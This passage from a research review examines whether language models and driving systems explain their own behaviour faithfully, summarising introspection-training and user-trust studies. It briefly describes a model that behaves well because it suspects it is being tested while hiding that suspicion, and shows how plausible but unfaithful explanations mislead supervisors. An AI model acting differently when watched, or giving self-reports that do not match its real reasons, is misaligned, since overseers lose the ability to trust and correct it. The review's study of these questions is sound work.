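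Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions about themselves and about each other, with 23,944 examples each time. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage for self-prediction with the same two models when the cause was a hint. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear when the behaviour is varied.

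Self-simulation could also explain the advantage. A model can answer a multiple-choice question again in one step, but it cannot write out a long alternative reply before answering yes or no. If self-simulation is the cause, the advantage should shrink as the behaviour gets harder to re-run. Researchers could test this by using the same hints with questions that need one-letter, one-sentence and one-page answers.

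### Disclosure of influences

A model that can detect an influence may still not mention it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) studied detecting and mentioning separately in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Like Atanasova and colleagues, they added a word to a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. A faithful explanation should mention the added word if the answer changed and omit it otherwise. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer to Jordan wanting to take credit, the explanation should mention "secretly".

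The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether the word had changed their answer. The correlation between these answers and the measured influence rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked for explanations, these models still did not mention the influences, and often stated generically that the word had not affected the decision.

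Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the added word when it had changed the answer and left it out when it had not. The reward for omission followed a 2025 measure by Siegel and others, whereas Atanasova and colleagues' test considered only words that had changed the answer. The word had changed the answer in half of the examples, so always mentioning it or never mentioning it would earn the reward only half the time. The correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

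They also ran both experiments with user opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", in place of random words. The paper gives the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for detecting these opinions and for disclosing them. This looks like a copying error, so the results with random words are safer to rely on.

Karvonen and colleagues also found a gap between detecting an influence on a model's answer and disclosing it. They gave Qwen3-8B online posts about a dispute, along with the user's opinion of who was in the wrong, and selected cases where the model had agreed with the user. The opinion had changed the model's verdict in half of these cases, while in the rest the model would probably have reached the same verdict without it. They tested one version of the model trained to answer yes-or-no questions and another trained to write explanations.

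| Version of Qwen3-8B | Cited the opinion when it mattered | Cited it when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on yes-or-no questions | 82% | 9% |
| Trained on written explanations | 84% | 82% |

For the first version, "cited" means it predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. The second version learned to attribute its verdict to the user's opinion almost every time. The training would appear to have worked if only the cases where the opinion mattered were checked, since the untrained model's explanations cited the opinion 1% of the time. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, learned to distinguish the cases to some extent, citing the opinion in 61% of cases where it mattered and 31% where it did not.

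One version learned from yes-or-no labels that recorded measured effects, and the other from explanations written by the investigating model, an observer with access to experimental results. Karvonen and colleagues think many of these written explanations are partly wrong or incomplete. They also gave the trained models' own explanations to other models that were trying to predict the effects of edits. Those explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the specific effects they confidently described were often wrong.

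### Training that changes the behaviour it describes

Fine-tuning a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves, so labels that were accurate before training may not be accurate afterwards. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their experiment, where they measured the influences before training and did not update them. Some of the improvement may have come from the models' decisions drifting towards the labels rather than from better reporting.

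Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model describes its current behaviour or its earlier behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change without a cue, using labels from the original model. They also added a penalty for changes in its ordinary behaviour:

loss = explanation loss + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour)

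The penalty reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it, so the original and trained models still behaved differently in some cases. In these cases, the trained model's explanations fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for decisions about whether to refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model's behaviour better.

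The result is surprising because no label described the new behaviour. Guo and colleagues also replaced all of Qwen's labels with labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of examples. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. In another test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions while it trained on explanations of ordinary ones. It then correctly predicted its own behaviour on the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time, with no training on explanations of them.

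Guo and colleagues suggest this may be a stronger form of privileged access. Self-simulation could also explain it. If the model has learned to answer the question again without the cue, its explanation will follow its current behaviour, whoever supplied the labels. The weaker result for refusals fits this account, since the model would have to work out what a free-form reply would contain.

The researchers also looked for a link between the answer and the explanation inside the network. They replaced internal activity at many points and measured the effect on both. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the one trained without it. This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, because it suggests that the explanation uses some of the same computation as the answer.

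A model's accurate reports can also come from a computation separate from the one they describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training a model to report simple internal signals. Ordinary fine-tuning produced what the paper calls causal bypass, in which the model's reports do not depend on the signal in the intended way. Altering the signals during training reduced this problem. Researchers could similarly test reports of how much ceiling height matters in Macbeth's choices by altering the activity behind the choice and checking whether the reported weight changes too.

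### Unmeasured causes

All these methods need an experiment that isolates a cause. Removing a hint or renaming a parameter is easy, but many influences are harder to separate. In most of their evaluations, Karvonen and colleagues left out both edits that changed several things at once and behaviour with no clear cause. Their filter for vague causes removed between one-third and two-thirds of the questions, depending on the model. The training examples in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) use the single most influential word in the input. The paper describes these examples as more faithful than the models' own explanations, but does not describe them as fully faithful.

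Some important causes may be impossible to isolate in an experiment. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested but never mentions the suspicion. An edit that makes the prompt look less like a test usually changes other things too. Self-reports would be most valuable in cases like this, where an experiment can't provide the answer, but nobody could check them for the same reason.

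Developers would therefore have to rely on transfer from causes they can measure to causes they cannot. The evidence for such transfer is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues found that training on varied conversations improved predictions about planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In the opposite direction, they report that the method in Hase and Potts's *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general questions. In Cheah and colleagues' experiments, training on random words gave Llama a weak ability to disclose user opinions (a correlation of 0.18) but did not give Qwen this ability. Training on opinions did not transfer to random words.

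Some failures may reflect too little training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) finds that faithful self-reports lag far behind a model's performance on the decisions it is reporting on, then emerge suddenly. A developer who tested early could wrongly conclude that the model would never learn to report faithfully.

These experiments have mostly used small models and short answers, and a driving network would be a harder case. Engineers could paint out traffic lights and cars in recorded scenes, measure which edits stopped the network from braking, and train it to report the results. They could leave pedestrians and shadows out of the training, and measure their effects only after the network had given its reports. If it correctly reported when a shadow had made it brake, that would be some reason to trust its reports about causes nobody had thought to test.

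## User studies of plausible explanations

Training a network to report measured causes takes thousands of experiments on that network, and a passenger who wonders why the car has stopped may only want an immediate, sensible answer. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) argued for such answers in *Rationalization*. They proposed that an artificial agent should explain each action as a person would, and accepted that the explanation might not reflect how the agent decided.

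Ehsan and colleagues argue that people accept one another's rationalizations as some insight into the speaker's mind, even when the speaker has no access to the real reasons. An agent that explained itself in the same way would be easy for non-experts to understand, and it could respond fast enough to work alongside them. They also hoped that people would feel more rapport with the agent, have more confidence in it and be more willing to use it.

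An accurate explanation can also be useless. Many game-playing agents learn to estimate how much future reward each move will bring, then choose the move with the highest estimate. "It had the highest value" accurately explains every such move, but it wouldn't help a rescue worker who needs to know why a robot turned back. Ehsan and colleagues say that a plausible explanation must still give some insight into what the agent is doing, and that people who need a more accurate one may need other tools as well.

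### The Frogger experiments

In the arcade game Frogger, the player moves a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. For the 2017 paper, 12 people thought aloud as they played, producing explanations for 225 moves. The researchers wrote a grammar that generated similar sentences for any situation, and trained a network on its output. The network's sentences matched the grammar's rule in 69% to 80% of test cases, depending on the map. These percentages measure how well the network learned the grammar, not whether its sentences were true of any agent.

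Next, 53 people watched three robots fetch food in a redesigned version of the game. The robots moved identically, but one gave rationalizations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. When people ranked the robots by how satisfying their explanations were, the rationalizing robot came first most often and the numerical robot came last most often. One participant said the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend". If the numbers were the values the agent used to choose its moves, people were least satisfied with the robot whose explanations were most faithful.

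Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with explanations from people playing the game. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and software transcribed the explanation for the player to correct. Sixty players explained more than 2,000 moves. A network then learned to produce an explanation from the layout of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.

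These labels are reasons that actors gave for their own actions within seconds of acting, so they are better evidence than an onlooker's guesses. But the method transfers them to a different agent, and the network receives only that agent's situation and action, not its reasons.

The researchers built two versions. The focused version received only the 7 × 7 grid of squares around the frog and tended to write short explanations of the immediate move. The complete version received the whole board and wrote longer explanations that mentioned plans.

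In the first user study, 128 people in two equal groups watched five moves. Each move came with three explanations: one from the network, one picked at random from the players' explanations, and the one that three researchers had agreed was the players' best. People rated on a five-point scale whether each explanation gave them confidence in the frog's ability, looked human-made, adequately justified the move and helped them understand it. Both versions of the network scored higher than the random explanations on all four questions, with an overall estimated advantage of 1.90, apparently in points on that scale. The best human explanations scored higher than the network's.

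The random explanations were a weak baseline, since they often described some other situation. The videos also showed moves by human players, so the ratings don't measure how well reasons taken from people fit an artificial agent's moves.

In a second study, 65 new people compared the two versions directly. The complete version gave more confidence to 48 of them, and the focused version to 15. Most also preferred the complete version for a robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18).

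Participants preferred the complete version because its explanations seemed to take in the whole picture, but an agent may not see all of it. The researchers had found that an agent could learn to play Frogger well from a limited window around the frog. The complete version's explanation of that agent's moves could cite a distant log that the agent had no information about. One participant wanted such explanations after a failure to "fix a problem within that reasoning", but the agent may not have reasoned that way.

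Neither paper tested whether explanations helped people work with the agent, for example by making its next move easier to predict. People can also feel rapport with an agent without gaining confidence in it. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that explained its moves in a game seemed more human-like than one that only announced them, but participants did not rate it as more competent or pick it to win more often.

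### Purposes that people see in cars

People who explain driving often describe what the car is trying to do. For the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain the actions of a blue car in short animations. Each person saw 7 of the 14 scenes and responded to four prompts about each:

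- describe what the car did
- explain why it chose those actions to reach its goal (a *teleological* explanation, about purpose)
- explain how the scene influenced it (*mechanistic*)
- describe changes to the scene that would have made it act differently (*counterfactual*)

Another 382 people rated 986 of the explanations, excluding the plain descriptions. In one scene, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians. The explanation that it did so to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5 for quality, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06.

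Raters preferred teleological and mechanistic explanations to counterfactual ones, but only slightly (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10), and the differences in trust were smaller still. How much an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals, desires or intentions was a better predictor of both quality and trust, whichever prompt the writer had answered.

Writers mentioned purposes even when nobody asked for them. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to", though this count is generous because the most common phrase was "wait to". The researchers told half of the writers that the car was self-driving, but this made no detectable difference to how much purpose raters found in the explanations or how good they judged them to be. The raters' questions always described the car as self-driving, so the comparison tests how people write about the two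 kinds of driver, not how they respond to explanations from them.

Gyevnar and colleagues point out that such language may be only a convenience, as when someone complains that a laptop "won't talk to the printer". They also acknowledge that a satisfying explanation may not help anyone predict what the car will do. The study couldn't test whether explanations were faithful, because the researchers had scripted the scenes and no driving system had chosen the car's actions.

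### Agreement with wrong answers

A satisfying explanation can do harm by making a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI model called Theta supplied the answers, some with a paragraph of supporting details.

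In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and gave them a bonus for each correct judgement. In one condition, a second model wrote an argument for each answer afterwards. Each condition had 25 people, and half the answers in each experiment were wrong.

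| Experiment | Answer | Accepted without explanation | Accepted with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Right | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Kim, Vaughan and colleagues | Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Palod and colleagues | Right | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| Palod and colleagues | Wrong | 54.2% | 58.0% |

Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 to 14 percentage points and with wrong answers by 4 to 5, so people's overall accuracy rose slightly. In the smaller experiment, the increase for wrong answers was about four judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

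People's opinion of the wrong answers changed much more. In the Theta experiment, explanations raised the rating for how well a wrong answer was justified from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7, nearly the same as for right answers with explanations (5.52). The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%.

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations and the model's own reasoning text are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures don't fully support this. The reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged, at 54.0%. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation.

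They got a result more relevant to models trained on observers' reasons when they asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the second model's arguments, even though that model had played no part in reaching the answers, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning text that the first model had written before answering. People's feeling that an explanation helped them understand a process is therefore poor evidence that it describes that process.

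Arguments can change people's opinions even on matters of common sense. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, had GPT-4o argue for or against 200 answers to everyday questions, and collected 3,000 human ratings of the answers on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table gives the average change compared with ratings made without arguments, for each of the two sets of questions.

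| Argument shown | Change for right answers | Change for wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the answer | −0.26 and −0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 and −1.08 | −0.49 and −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 and −0.65 | +0.05 and −0.17 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible by almost half a point, but they made right answers seem less plausible, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the studies could explain part of each change. Those differences can't explain the gap between ratings with supporting arguments and ratings with opposing ones, which was about a point for wrong answers.

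### Uses of a plausible but unfaithful reason

How much an unfaithful reason matters depends on what the listener wants it for. The easiest case is a listener who wants to feel comfortable. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) showed 232 people simulated drives in which a self-driving car always drove well but sometimes explained itself wrongly. In some drives the car correctly said it was braking but said the reason was a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing. In others it got the manoeuvre wrong too. People rated three outcomes from 0 to 10.

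| Explanation | Satisfaction with explanation | Comfort relying on car | Confidence in driving | Would rely on car instead of taking control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 6.38 | 4.59 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.13 | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.20 | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16% |

"Correct" here means that the explanation matched the scene. If the car had announced a pedestrian but a shadow had triggered the brakes, passengers would have been just as comfortable. A plausible reason is enough to reassure them as long as nothing they see contradicts it, but whether they should be reassured depends on how safely the car drives.

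Plausible reasons can also help with coordination. People who share a road with a self-driving car need to predict what it will do, and Mayne and colleagues found that an outsider's explanation helps with prediction almost as much as a model's own. Purposes are especially useful for prediction because they stay the same when circumstances change. For example, a driver who wants to get home will take another route if the road is closed. But plausible reasons can be dangerous in unusual cases. If a car brakes only when it detects the brake lights of other cars, a pedestrian who has learned that it stops "because the light is red" may step out in front of it at a red light when there is no other traffic.

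An unfaithful reason can be worse than none for debugging, because it can lead engineers to look for the wrong fault. At best, it gives them a hypothesis to test.

After a crash, a plausible reason could mislead people about who is to blame. A model trained on observers' explanations tends to give a reason that would have justified the manoeuvre, and an investigator might treat this as evidence of what happened. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could also play down its own responsibility by describing the car as having purposes. "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" makes it sound as if the car decided, and draws attention away from its designers.

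Safety oversight is the hardest case because supervisors are looking for exceptions, which is where a plausible reason is least reliable. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning correlated strongly with their agreement with the model's verdict (0.82) and negatively with noticing the flaw (−0.45). In the Theta experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Training that makes explanations more plausible but no more faithful would remove some of these warning signs.

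### What disclosure would change

A developer could label each explanation as a description of why drivers usually brake in such a scene, not a record of why this car braked. The label would matter most to engineers, investigators and supervisors, who would know to look for other evidence, though the label would not supply it. It might also make passengers less comfortable, although they would have a more accurate idea of what the explanations meant.

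None of the experiments on wrong answers tested such a label, and people may not notice unfaithful explanations without help. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) showed 99 people news headlines suggested by language models, some with deliberately false justifications. People trusted the responses with false justifications as much as the others when they rated each response separately, and ranked them lower only when comparing responses side by side. Stated trust can miss effects on behaviour. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users of a highly accurate classifier reported equal trust whether its explanations were faithful or random, but followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful.

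Giving people something to check may work better than a warning. In the Theta experiment, links to sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers back to 76.9%. Palod and colleagues found that arguments on both sides lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9%, but the study had so few participants that this could be chance. Sources and opposing arguments help people judge whether an answer is right, but they don't show why the model gave it.

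Disclosing the agent's real numbers also has risks. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in a robot whose explanations were numerical. Some of those without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they couldn't understand it.

Researchers could test a label with recorded stops whose causes they have measured. Two groups of passengers would watch the same stops with the same explanations, but only one group would see the label. The researchers could then compare how comfortable each group felt and how often each correctly predicted what the car would do at a red light with no car ahead.
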